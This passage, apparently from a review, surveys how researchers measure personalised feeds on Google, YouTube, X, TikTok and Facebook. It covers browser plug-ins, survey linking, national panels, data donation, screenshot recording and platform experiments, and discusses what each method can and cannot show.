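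*Social-Annotate* (Najafi, Uluturk and Varol, 2026) describes an extension that saves posts on 12 platforms, places survey questions next to them and can alter what people see in experiments. The extension can largely repair itself when a platform's layout changes. A large language model receives the page's code and a description of the information the extension needs, and proposes new selectors. The software checks these against a saved copy of the page and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. It then opens the page in a real browser, scrolls, fills in a test form and checks that the stored record contains the right details, such as the time of the post. A person must review and approve the changes before they take effect.

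The repair worked on all five archived versions of X that Najafi and colleagues tried, dating from 2010 to 2026, but it could not recover post times from the 2010 page. It also worked on two archived versions of Bluesky and on current pages from Reddit, Mastodon, WhatsApp, Telegram and Truth Social. LinkedIn's page was too long for the model to process. The team did not test Instagram, where some content appears only after a click, so it is missing from a saved page.

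These results are encouraging because the problem used to need a programmer on call, but they come from saved pages rather than a panel in daily use. Platforms often show different layouts to different users, so a repair that works on the researcher's copy may fail for some participants. The tests also checked whether the extension could find its target content, not whether it avoided collecting private material. In a plug-in like Haim and Nienierza's, a selector that found every post but misread the "public" symbol would pass most of these checks and still collect friends' private posts. The human approval step is therefore important, at least until the tests also cover privacy.

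### Why the recordings need surveys

A record of a participant's feed can't show whether the feed changed their politics, so researchers need to ask them about their political views, ideally before the recording starts and again afterwards.

Some questions need more than an opinion survey, such as whether personalised news makes people better informed because it suits their interests and abilities. Bodo and colleagues planned to study this with knowledge tests, interviews and group discussions. Haim and Nienierza's plug-in displayed a link to the second survey two weeks after installation, so the survey covered the same two weeks as the recordings. In principle, such a survey could ask people about particular posts from their own feeds.

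Another advantage of an established panel is that its managers already know a lot about the people who refuse to take part. If those people answered earlier surveys much as the participants did, the sample is more trustworthy. Researchers who recruit through a browser advertisement have no such information about the people who ignored it.

Researchers can link a recording to a survey reliably only if both come from the same person, and households share computers. If Maria uses the laptop of Tom, a participant, the cooking videos she sees will be matched to his survey answers. WebTrack records only after the participant has logged in with a personal code, which helps if Tom logs out before Maria uses the laptop. Haim and Nienierza tied each plug-in to a scrambled version of the participant's Facebook account number, and the software ignored anyone else who logged in to Facebook on that browser.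 This is more reliable, but it works only on sites with accounts.

Browsing recordings linked to survey answers reveal much more about a person than either does alone. WebTrack's team stored the two under different codes, and only the project's leaders had the table that connected them. Rally reduced the privacy risk by sending researchers less data. In one of its studies, software in the participant's browser classified each news article and reported only the result, so the researchers never received the article's address or text. As a result, they can't check the classification later or use the same data to study a new question.

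Adam and colleagues doubt that plug-in recordings should be treated as the truth when checking what people report about themselves, because the recordings have gaps too. If someone reports reading the news every day and the plug-in records two visits a week, the person may be exaggerating or may read the news on a phone.

### The proposal for national panels

Bodo and colleagues saw Robin as a stopgap. They proposed that countries set up permanent, representative panels whose members would let researchers see all their online behaviour, under the supervision of independent third parties. Their model was Nielsen's tracking of television audiences. With a standing panel, research teams would not each have to build their own software and find their own participants. They would also have data from before and after a platform changed its algorithm.

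A panel for personalised media is far more intrusive than a television panel, and harder to recruit for, because it has to save the content itself, separately for each member. A television meter only has to note the channel and the time, since everyone who watches that channel gets roughly the same programme.

In Germany, the public research institute GESIS runs a permanent panel that records only on computers, and only members who volunteer to be recorded. Researchers will be able to link the recordings to survey answers, but GESIS is still preparing the data for release. In the United States, the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University combines a browser extension with phone apps and surveys, and is designed to share its data with approved outside researchers.

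Neither of these offers the full view that Bodo and colleagues had in mind, and participants may never agree to provide one. Panel size is also a limit, especially for a regulator who wants to know about narrowly targeted advertisements or prices. If a platform shows an advertisement to one user in 10,000, a representative panel of 1,600 people has only about a 15% chance of including anyone who saw it.

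## What plug-in panels have found about search, video, news and social feeds

Without the national panels that Bodo and colleagues proposed, researchers have mostly recruited their own, often for a single platform and a few weeks or months. Recording both what people are shown and what they engage with seems to offer a simple way to separate the user's choices from the algorithm's. If a platform showed two people the same things and they clicked on different ones, the difference in what they read seems to come from their own choices.

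### What Google showed and what people clicked

Before the German federal election of September 2017, Krafft and colleagues asked the public to install a browser plug-in that searched Google automatically (*What did you see?*, 2018). With publicity from the news site Spiegel Online, they reached 4,384 installations. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in ran the same 16 searches for parties and politicians on Google and Google News and sent the results to the researchers' server. Everyone searched for the same words at the same times, so differences in wording could not explain differences in results.

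The drawback is that participants had not chosen these searches and did not have to look at the results. The automatic searches also raised the search volume that Google Trends reported for some of the politicians. Studies with fixed searches have generally found that Google returns much the same news sites to everyone, mostly mainstream national ones, but people also differ in what they search for.

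Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, recorded people's Google searches around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. Participants answered a survey about their politics and installed an extension that saved the Google results pages they opened. The researchers also collected the results participants clicked and their full browser history. The published analysis covered 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University. The detailed figures here come from the 2022 preprint, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, which covered 276 and 459.

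Each news site's slant score ran from −1 (shared only by Democrats in a large Twitter sample) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows the gap in average slant between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In the Google results people saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| In the Google results people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| In all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

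On this scale, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* are 0.026 apart, and Fox News and Breitbart are 0.134 apart. So in 2020 Google showed the two groups very similar news. The small differences were largely due to people's age, other characteristics and what they searched for. Someone who searches for a conservative commentator by name will probably see more conservative sites, whatever Google knows about them.

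Clicks differed more. Even after the researchers allowed for search terms, strong Republicans clicked on sites 0.09 points further right than independents did in 2018, and 0.06 points further right in 2020. Strong Democrats' clicks did not differ significantly from independents'. Strong Republicans also clicked on more unreliable news than strong Democrats, although Google had not shown them more of it. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices led them to partisan and unreliable news more than Google's algorithm did.

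The evidence for that conclusion is better in 2020 than in 2018. In 2018 the researchers took clicks from Google's activity log, which began before people installed the extension. They therefore had 279,680 clicks but only 105,327 results pages, and the two sets covered different periods. In 2020 they recorded both clicks and results pages while the extension was running.

The last row of the table is also harder to interpret than the second. People's overall browsing includes news they reached from Facebook or Twitter, so other companies' algorithms may have contributed to the larger gap. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings don't let platforms like Google "off the hook". In 2018, Google showed at least one unreliable news site on about 2% of the average participant's results pages.

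### Who reaches extreme channels on YouTube

In 2021, Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined the common fear that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers to extreme channels step by step. They used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The records covered other websites too, so the researchers could see how people arrived at a video. Many views began with a link on another site, and people's interest in radical videos was related to what they read elsewhere online. Like the records in the team's 2023 experiment with counterfactual bots, these records did not include what YouTube had recommended.

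Chen and colleagues (2023) used browser plug-ins and a survey to study 1,181 Americans in 2020. Watching "alternative" or extremist YouTube channels was fairly rare. Those who did tended to express more hostile sexism in the survey and were often already subscribers. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who had not subscribed. However, YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019, so the study can't show whether recommendations led people to these channels in earlier years.

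*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which discusses both studies, treats subscribing as a sign of personal preference but notes that recommendations may have led viewers to the channels first. Suppose YouTube recommended an extreme channel to Tom in January and he subscribed. A panel that began recording in March might show that he reached all 20 of the channel's videos through his subscription. Every view would then count as his own choice, although he might never have found the channel without the recommendation.

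### Does the route to the news matter?

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) analysed the web histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online to find out whether social networks and search engines change the politics of what people read. When people came to articles through social networks or search engines, the average political distance between readers was larger, but readers also saw more from the side they usually read less.

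People's reading can move further apart even as each person reads more from the other side. Suppose outlets are scored from 0 (only liberal readers) to 1 (only conservative readers). When Maria and Tom go directly to their favourite sites, she reads an outlet at 0.45 and he reads one at 0.55. Through social media, she reads articles from outlets at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and he reads articles from outlets at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Their averages are now 0.4 and 0.6, so the gap between them has doubled, but each also reads more from the other side. A researcher would find this worrying if they measured only the gap between the two readers, and reassuring if they measured only how narrow each person's reading was.

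Neither effect applied to most of what people read, because they usually went straight to the home pages of their favourite outlets, which were typically mainstream.

Later tracking research supports the more reassuring half of the result. Scharkow and colleagues (2020) found that using social networks and other intermediaries was associated with more visits to news sites and a wider range of sources. *Novelty in News Search* cites evidence that search engines can also widen the range of news people read, although Google's results tend to concentrate on a few outlets. Nikolov and colleagues found that social media led people to a narrower range of sites than search engines did. This is compatible with the other findings, because social media can add variety to someone's news while adding less than a search engine would.

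In *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) compared online and television news audiences using billions of records of browsing and viewing from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that roughly 4% of Americans were in politically segregated audiences online, compared with 17% through television. People can therefore have a one-sided news diet without personalised ranking.

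WebTrack's recordings suggested that most of the political pages people open are not on news sites, and a larger study supports this. *Non-News Websites Expose People to More Political Content Than News Websites* (2024) combined surveys of 7,266 people in three countries with records of more than 106 million web visits. The researchers trained software to recognise political content on any site, including shopping and entertainment sites. Only 3.4% of visits were to news sites, and the share of those that concerned politics ranged from 14% in the Netherlands to 36% in the United States.

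In 1,000 typical visits, about 34 would be to news sites, and about 8 of those would concern politics. About 15 of the other 966 visits (1.6%) would also concern politics, so a study limited to news sites would miss about two-thirds of visits to political pages. Political pages outside news sites may matter as much as the news, since visits to them were at least as strongly associated with people's democratic attitudes and behaviour.

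A survey would probably miss even more. According to *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, people overstate how much news they follow, and questionnaires can cover only a handful of outlets. But tracking studies often call a page visit "exposure", although opening a page is a form of engagement. Someone who scrolls past 40 political posts without clicking may have no political visits in such data.

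### X's ranking against a chronological feed

X's software chooses posts before users ask for anything, so it may have more influence on what people see than Google, where they begin by typing a search. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of each participant's feed in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter.

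The 806 American participants installed a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about each of these roughly 20 tweets, in random order. For each political tweet, they said which side it was on, whether its author was hostile to the other side and how it made them feel about both sides.

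An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives these shares of the political tweets:

| Political tweets | Chronological feed | Personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the other side | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

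Among tweets that took a side, the ranking reduced the share from the reader's own side from 81% to 76%, so it didn't create a filter bubble in the usual sense. Yet people felt slightly worse about the opposing side (by 0.17 standard deviations) after reading tweets from the personalised feed. Part of the explanation may be that the opposing side's tweets often attacked the reader's own side, in which case seeing more of them would not make readers more sympathetic.

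Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the personalised feed overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the opposing side. Hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same. A platform has far more tweets to choose from, so it might find more civil ones from the opposing side.

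Because the two main feeds came from the same person at the same moment, differences between participants can't explain the results. However, the participants were unusual. They came from an online crowd-working site, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a large election survey. They also answered questions about every tweet, including ones they might normally have scrolled past. Because they gave their reactions immediately, the study can't show whether the effect on their feelings lasted.

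In separate recordings made in 2023 during a field experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm favoured conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia.

### Does X show people what makes them angry?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the values expressed in posts matched the values people said they held. It did not measure anger, although Engadget's August 2026 story about the study, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reported that X showed people infuriating posts, and showed more of them to Democrats.

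In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed an extension that recorded their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from the accounts they follow. They also reported their own values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and societal security. A language model identified the values expressed in each post. The researchers then used only posts from followed accounts to estimate which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed, an effect they call amplification.

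The researchers compared the ranking of each participant's personal values with the ranking of the values in their feed, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A second study by the same team found a similar correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats.

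The ranking boosted posts about tradition, following rules and societal security the most, and put posts about caring and concern for others at a disadvantage. A post in favour of tradition may be calm in tone, even if it annoys some Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the gap between the parties. People generally liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If a Democrat replies to argue with a post, the software may therefore show them more posts of the same kind, leading to more such replies.

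The evidence for this loop is thin. From 149 people, the researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies that they could analyse for values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. Epstein also told 404 Media that the study was observational and that X may simply contain more right-wing material, as Gault (2026) reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

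Another possibility is that X promotes the same values to everyone. If Democrats care less about tradition than Republicans do, promoting posts about tradition in every feed would produce a larger mismatch for Democrats, even if the software learned nothing from their replies. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) offers some support for both explanations. In that audit, the For You feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, which suggests that X favours such posts in general. But the feed amplified toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning users and had no significant effect on the amount of toxic content right-leaning users saw, so the ranking differed between the two groups in at least this respect.

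X has since changed its algorithm. Responding to the news reports, Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said that angry replies had been causing people to see more infuriating posts. Bier said that in July 2026 the company increased the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold, and that such content then fell by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer had noticed no improvement. The recordings date from 2024, so they can't show whether the change worked.

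### Choice and algorithm in the same record

Users and algorithms both shape exposure and engagement. As with Maria's cycling feed, what people see depends partly on their past choices, and those choices depended partly on what the platform had offered them.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm also influences their baseline, the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them. Suppose that 40% of the political tweets in a chronological feed would have been angry if people had found every account by themselves, and that the algorithm raised this to the observed 52% by leading them to angrier accounts. Its full effect would then be 22 percentage points, the difference between 40% and the personalised feed's 62%, but comparing the two feeds would show only 10.

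The Google study has a similar weakness. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for what people searched for, which let them compare Google's treatment of people who made similar searches. But a person may search for a politician's name because a post about that politician appeared in their Facebook feed an hour earlier. The search is then partly a result of Facebook's algorithm, and adjusting for it removes that influence from the comparison. A study could also make the opposite mistake and attribute to an algorithm someone's exposure to material they would have looked for anyway.

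Averages can also hide the difference between a small effect on everyone and a large effect on a few people. Suppose Google's personalisation moved the results of 1% of users half a point to the right on the slant scale and had no effect on the rest. The average would move by only 0.005. In Robertson and colleagues' 2020 sample of 459 people, four or five would be affected, and they would be easy to overlook. The sample might also miss them altogether, since people with unusual media habits may be less willing to install a researcher's plug-in. Even a share as small as the 4% of Americans whom Muise and colleagues classed as segregated online would amount to more than ten million people.

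In 2020, 7.2% of participants, or about 33 people, made 90% of the clicks from Google to unreliable news sites, while 25.1% of participants accounted for 90% of the times such sites appeared in results. Google showed unreliable news to many more people than regularly clicked on it, which suggests that the heaviest readers differed from the others mainly in what they chose. The data don't show how those 33 people acquired the habit.

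It would help to recruit extra people from the groups of most interest, as Robertson and colleagues did with strong partisans in 2018. The heaviest readers of unreliable news were a narrower group than that, mostly older people who called themselves strong Republicans. To study how people start reading it heavily, researchers would need to recruit them before they start, when nobody knows who they will be.

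## Data donation and phone recording: reaching apps that plug-ins cannot

A plug-in records only browser activity, and only from the day someone installs it, so it can't show how an older habit began. Platforms keep their own records of what people watched on phones and computers, often going back months. In data donation, users ask a platform for a copy of their data and pass it to researchers.

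The method matters most for apps such as TikTok. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an audit with test accounts, reports that TikTok gets about two-thirds of its traffic from mobile devices. Plug-ins can't reach such apps because phone operating systems prevent apps from reading each other's storage and memory, and TikTok's app accepts no extensions. This stops a malicious game from reading someone's banking app, but it also stops researchers from reading the feed directly. They can still obtain the platform's records through the user, or capture what the phone displays.

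### One donation from request to analysis

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure. Participants request their data in the TikTok app's settings. People in the European Union have a legal right to receive this data. A few days later, participants can download a file and open it in the researchers' tool, Social Media Donator. On the participant's own device, the tool deletes private messages, profile details, IP addresses, purchases and uploads, so the researchers never receive them. Participants who don't trust the tool can run the same script offline.

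Maria then chooses which of the remaining records to donate. Only her viewing history is compulsory, and she receives $5 for it. Most other records, such as her likes and searches, add $1 each. Beside the search history, she sees a warning that unusual searches could reveal who she is. She sends her selection to the researchers with one click. In practice, at least 95% of donors shared each type of record.

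Other teams can use open-source tools such as OSD2F and Port instead of writing their own software. Port runs in the participant's browser, where it extracts the records a study needs and displays them as tables. Participants can delete rows before they agree to send anything.

TikTok's viewing history contains only a link to each video and the time the user started watching it, so researchers have to look up everything else. Zannettou and colleagues found descriptions, lengths and other details for 83% of 4.9 million different videos. The rest had been deleted or made private. They estimated viewing time from the gap between the start of one video and the start of the next, and treated any gap longer than 105 seconds as a break from the app.

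Paying donors also attracts cheats. The researchers measured the Jaccard overlap between viewing histories and found 31 duplicates or near-duplicates submitted under different email addresses.

Donors can help interpret their own records. Merten, Münch and Schuster (2024), in *I Really Thought I Would Use More Than Just Google*, surveyed journalists, collected their browser histories and interviewed them about the results. The journalists' reports of how they used social media and news sites differed systematically from their browser histories.

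### What the files leave out

TikTok shows one video at a time and plays it automatically, so its viewing history is close to a full record of exposure. Other services show several items at once. A YouTube history, for example, lists the videos someone opened but not the ones they scrolled past on the homepage. *Improving the Science of Adolescent Social Media and Mental Health*, a review of ways to measure teenagers' social media use, notes that donated data often captures posting and liking but not passive scrolling. Robertson and colleagues compared what people were offered on Google with what they chose, but researchers can't do this with a file that leaves out what people scrolled past.

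TikTok's file also doesn't show whether a video came from the For You feed, the Following feed, a search or a friend's link. It omits the video's ranking score and the candidates that TikTok rejected. Zannettou and colleagues treated all the videos as recommendations. Only 10.3% of views were of videos from accounts the donor already followed, so few can have come from the Following feed, but the researchers could not separate out searches and shared links.

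Some of the records TikTok does provide are incomplete. Two months of likes were missing for all 347 of Zannettou and colleagues' donors, and the list of comments didn't identify the videos people had commented on. For a later study, *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), Masood, Kannan and colleagues received lists of likes from only 66 of 100 donors and lists of shares from 54.

Viewing histories seem more reliable. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025; not the team that simulated Amazon shoppers) compared some of their own TikTok activity with their files and found nothing missing. But they report that TikTok provides only the last 180 days of viewing, so a donated file may start too late to show how a habit began. Deleted videos are another gap. Some probably broke TikTok's rules, so researchers studying harmful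 content may lose the videos they most need.

### Who donates

Yang and colleagues invited 1,590 TikTok users who had answered a survey to donate their data. The number of participants fell at each stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 1,590 |
| Signed up to donate | 430 |
| Returned to the donation site | 187 |
| Donated a usable file | 107 |

Of those invited, 6.7% donated a usable file. Of the 80 people who returned but could not donate, 48 had fewer than 90 days of viewing and 32 had a file in the wrong format. The researchers suspect most of those who never returned were worried about privacy. The wait for the file may also have discouraged some people, whereas a plug-in takes only minutes to install.

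About 43% of those who signed up came back, compared with the 36% of consenting participants from whom WebTrack recorded any visits. Both methods probably lose the people who care most about privacy. Plug-in panels also favour people who use a computer, while TikTok donors tend to be young and heavy users. In Yang and colleagues' survey, 27% of respondents met the criteria for being "highly likely addicted" to TikTok, compared with 36% of donors, partly because the study required 90 days of viewing. In Masood and colleagues' study, 96% of donors were under 35, compared with about 70% of TikTok users. Payment can also change who takes part. Zannettou and colleagues advertised to Americans, yet slightly more than half of their donors were in Africa, where the money may have been worth more to them. One clear advantage of donation over a plug-in panel is that people can't have changed their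 past behaviour because a researcher was going to see it, though they can still look through the file and decide not to share it.

### What donations show about TikTok's feed

Zannettou and colleagues' 347 donors provided records of 9.2 million video views from July 2020 to February 2022. The researchers lined up the histories by each person's first recorded day and followed them for 120 days of use. Average viewing time rose from 29 minutes a day to more than 50. The share of videos that people watched to the end stayed at around 45%, but the share they liked rose from 6% to 12% for accounts they didn't follow and from 12% to 18% for accounts they followed.

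Everyone in the study was still using TikTok, so the averages exclude people who had grown bored and left. These increases therefore don't show that the app's recommendations became more compelling. Donors followed about 40 accounts on the first day and 350 after 120 days, but videos from those accounts stayed at about 10% of what they watched. Following more accounts gave them little extra influence over their feeds.

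None of this measures variety, but Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) came closer in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* by asking how much of a feed people's earlier behaviour could explain. They took the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 of the same donors. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos the user had liked or watched to the end, or coming from an account the user followed. They labelled all other videos "exploration".

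Slightly more than half of the videos met at least one condition. But popular hashtags produce some matches by chance, so the researchers also swapped videos at random between users, and 20% still matched. For automated accounts that watched, liked and followed at random, the figure was 31%. Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok used people's interests to choose 30% to 50% of the videos. The lower figure comes from subtracting the 20% of chance matches from the total. That subtracts too much, because only videos that weren't personalised can match by chance. If x is the personalised share and every personalised video meets a condition, then

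x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5

which gives x = 0.375, or about 38%.

The true share could be higher, because TikTok may recognise interests that hashtags don't reveal. The share may also have changed since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which used test accounts, reports results towards the lower end of the range and suggests that TikTok may now explore more with new users.

Vombatkere and colleagues also found that donors with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of videos, compared with 3% for donors with the least personalised feeds. Videos from followed accounts made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The researchers concluded that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation, but their method makes this result hard to avoid. When someone likes more videos, later videos have more chances to match a liked one, so the personalisation score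 would rise even if TikTok ignored likes.

Masood and colleagues measured variety directly in a study they presented in 2026. An AI model analysed the pictures and sound of 2.65 million videos, and software sorted them into 100 groups, such as videos of pets or make-up tutorials. To check the groups, the researchers showed 22 people two pairs of videos, one pair from the same group and the other from different groups. The participants identified the same-group pair 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

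On an average day, donors saw videos from about 52 of the 100 groups but spent half their viewing time on five. Over 160 days, the top five groups took up only 21% of a typical donor's time, because about four of the top five changed from one day to the next. The share of time spent on each day's top five did not rise over the period, so the data showed no sign of the steady narrowing that feedback-loop models predict. Masood and colleagues describe this pattern as short-term "micro-bubbles" within a varied longer-term diet.

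Some of the daily change may be due to chance. Even if someone's interests and feed never changed, two or three long videos could put a different group in the top five each day, and the five largest groups on any one day would take up a larger share of viewing time than the five largest over six months. The researchers could test this by shuffling each donor's videos across days and repeating the calculation. The measure also depends on how long people watched, so it reflects their choices as well as TikTok's.

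The groups reveal little about viewpoints. One consists of videos of people talking into microphones, so a feed could switch from a socialist podcast to a conservative one without any change in measured variety. Masood and colleagues also report that donors saw less popular videos over time, and conclude that the feed became more individual. But they measured popularity by likes, which they looked up afterwards, when the more recent videos had had less time to collect them.

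They also tested the common belief that liking a video immediately brings more videos like it. The ten videos after a like were less similar to the liked video than the ten before it. Likes may still have a slower effect that the study could not detect, since its longest comparison covered 100 videos, about a third of what the average donor watched in a day. All the data predates TikTok's change of ownership in the United States and its new terms of January 2026.

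Light users may have a different experience. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) compares how many categories of video each user of a short-video app had interacted with. Over seven days, this measure of narrowness stayed stable for people who watched at least three videos a day and rose for those who watched fewer. But a week is short, and someone who watches two videos a day can't cover many categories in that time.

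### Recording the screen

Researchers can record what a phone displays directly. Android's MediaProjection interface lets an app capture the screen. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used it to take a screenshot every five seconds during a sample of people's phone sessions. Unlike a donated file, a screenshot can show which feed was open and what someone scrolled past.

For *Identification, Impacts, and Opportunities of Three Common Measurement Considerations*, Muise, Ram and colleagues (2023) collected 4.9 million screenshots from 115 American adults, each over two weeks in late 2019 or early 2020. Software extracted the text and searched it for political terms. Political content took up 1.68% of the average person's screen time, and only 9% of that content came through a news app. A study that recorded only news apps would have missed the rest, much as web studies limited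 to news sites miss most visits to political pages.

Almost half of the political items appeared in a single screenshot. Many others probably appeared in none, because a post on the screen for one second has a one-in-five chance of being captured. Suppose Tom scrolls past ten posts at one a second and then watches one video for ten seconds. On average, two screenshots will show posts and two will show the video. They correctly show that he spent half his time on the video, but they capture only three of the 11 items, so his feed looks less varied than it was. More frequent screenshots would reduce the problem, but *Balancing media selections over time*, a study of 178 adults, warns that they may overburden people's phones.

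Screenshots also produce a lot of data. For *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026), 145 people contributed 111 million screenshots in a year, or more than 1,000 hours of screen time each. Privacy is harder to protect in screenshots than in a donated file, where software can delete all private messages at once. A screenshot may include a message from a friend who never agreed to take part.

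In March 2026, researchers at Stanford released an open-source Android platform for such studies, intended mainly for health research. It requires no coding (Stanford University, *What your phone knows could help scientists understand your health*, 2026). Participants can pause the recording, for example before opening a banking app, and each study needs approval from an ethics board and Google's app store. The platform excludes iPhone users, who made up about two-thirds of Yang and colleagues' TikTok donors.

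Researchers can also use Android's accessibility services. These help people with disabilities use their phones, for instance by reading the screen aloud, so the services can obtain text from other apps. *A Need-finding Study for Understanding Text Entry in Smartphone App Usage* (2021) used a tracker built on these services to record taps and on-screen text in all of a phone's native apps, though not in web apps. *ScreenTK* (2024) proposes collecting screen text continuously to avoid the five-second gaps. On TikTok, this could capture a video's caption but not what happens in the video.

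Google may not allow research apps to read other apps' screens through accessibility services. According to *A Systematic Survey on Android API Usage for Data-Driven Analytics with Smartphones* (2021), Android's documentation reserves these services for helping users with disabilities. Criminals also use them to spy on people, and *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) ranks this second among the main ways that malware abuses Android. A research app that uses them looks much like the malware Google is trying to block.

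## What platforms' own data and experiments show

Donated files and screen recordings show what reached a person's phone. Platforms also record which posts they considered but left out. They have this data for every user and can give a random group a different algorithm.

Suppose Maria's friends share 1,000 political links in a month, 300 of them from the side she opposes, and Facebook shows her 200, including 40 from that side. A plug-in would record that 20% of the links she saw came from the opposing side, but only Facebook would know that the share was 30% before ranking. Platform records that cover everyone also include the small groups that plug-in panels tend to miss. Random assignment helps establish cause. If Facebook turns off ranking for a randomly chosen half of a large group, the two halves are otherwise alike on average, so a clear difference between them afterwards must come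 from the change.

Most published research of this kind uses data from 2020 or earlier, when Facebook's feed consisted mainly of posts from friends, Pages and groups that people had chosen to follow.

### Film ratings and friends' links

Nguyen (2014) used the rating histories of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to test whether recommendations narrowed people's choices. The team dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had suggested those films to learn about new users. It also dropped ratings from the next three months, when people might be rating films they had seen before joining. It divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. It then compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

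The films people rated became more alike over time, and so did the films MovieLens recommended. But the range of films narrowed less for users who took recommendations than for those who ignored them. Aridor and colleagues later built their model of cautious film viewers to explain this result. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, though, so those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with.

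Facebook's researchers were the first to measure what ranking removed from a social media feed. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) tracked news links through to clicks for 10.1 million American users over six months. They scored each story by the politics of the people who shared it and called it "cross-cutting" if its score put it on the opposite political side from the reader.

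| Step | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of stories that friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Further reduction from Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction from the user's clicks | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows show how much less likely a cross-cutting story was to get through that step than a story from the reader's own side. The choice of friends had by far the largest effect for liberals. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did, but for liberals the algorithm's ranking filtered out slightly more than their choices of what to click.

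Facebook also influences who users befriend by suggesting people to them. Messing later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the 2015 study's conclusion had ignored this. That study also covered only the small minority of users who stated their politics on their profiles.

### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random group of accounts on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to measure how much ranking amplified the reach of politicians' tweets. An amplification of 0% means the tweets reached the same share of users in both groups, and 100% means the share was twice as large among users with ranking.

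In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Britain it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%, and in Canada it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. The researchers found no evidence that it amplified parties at the extremes more than moderate ones.

Because Twitter had assigned the timelines at random, its experiment is much better evidence about cause than Facebook's funnel. It doesn't show that anyone's feed became narrower, since a feed that amplifies both parties could contain more political variety than one that amplifies neither. It also doesn't explain the lean to the right, which could come from how the software was built or how users responded to the tweets. The 2026 audit of X with AI agents also found that ranking favoured right-leaning posts, so the lean may have persisted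 through Twitter's change of owner and its changes to the algorithm.

### One link or a whole website

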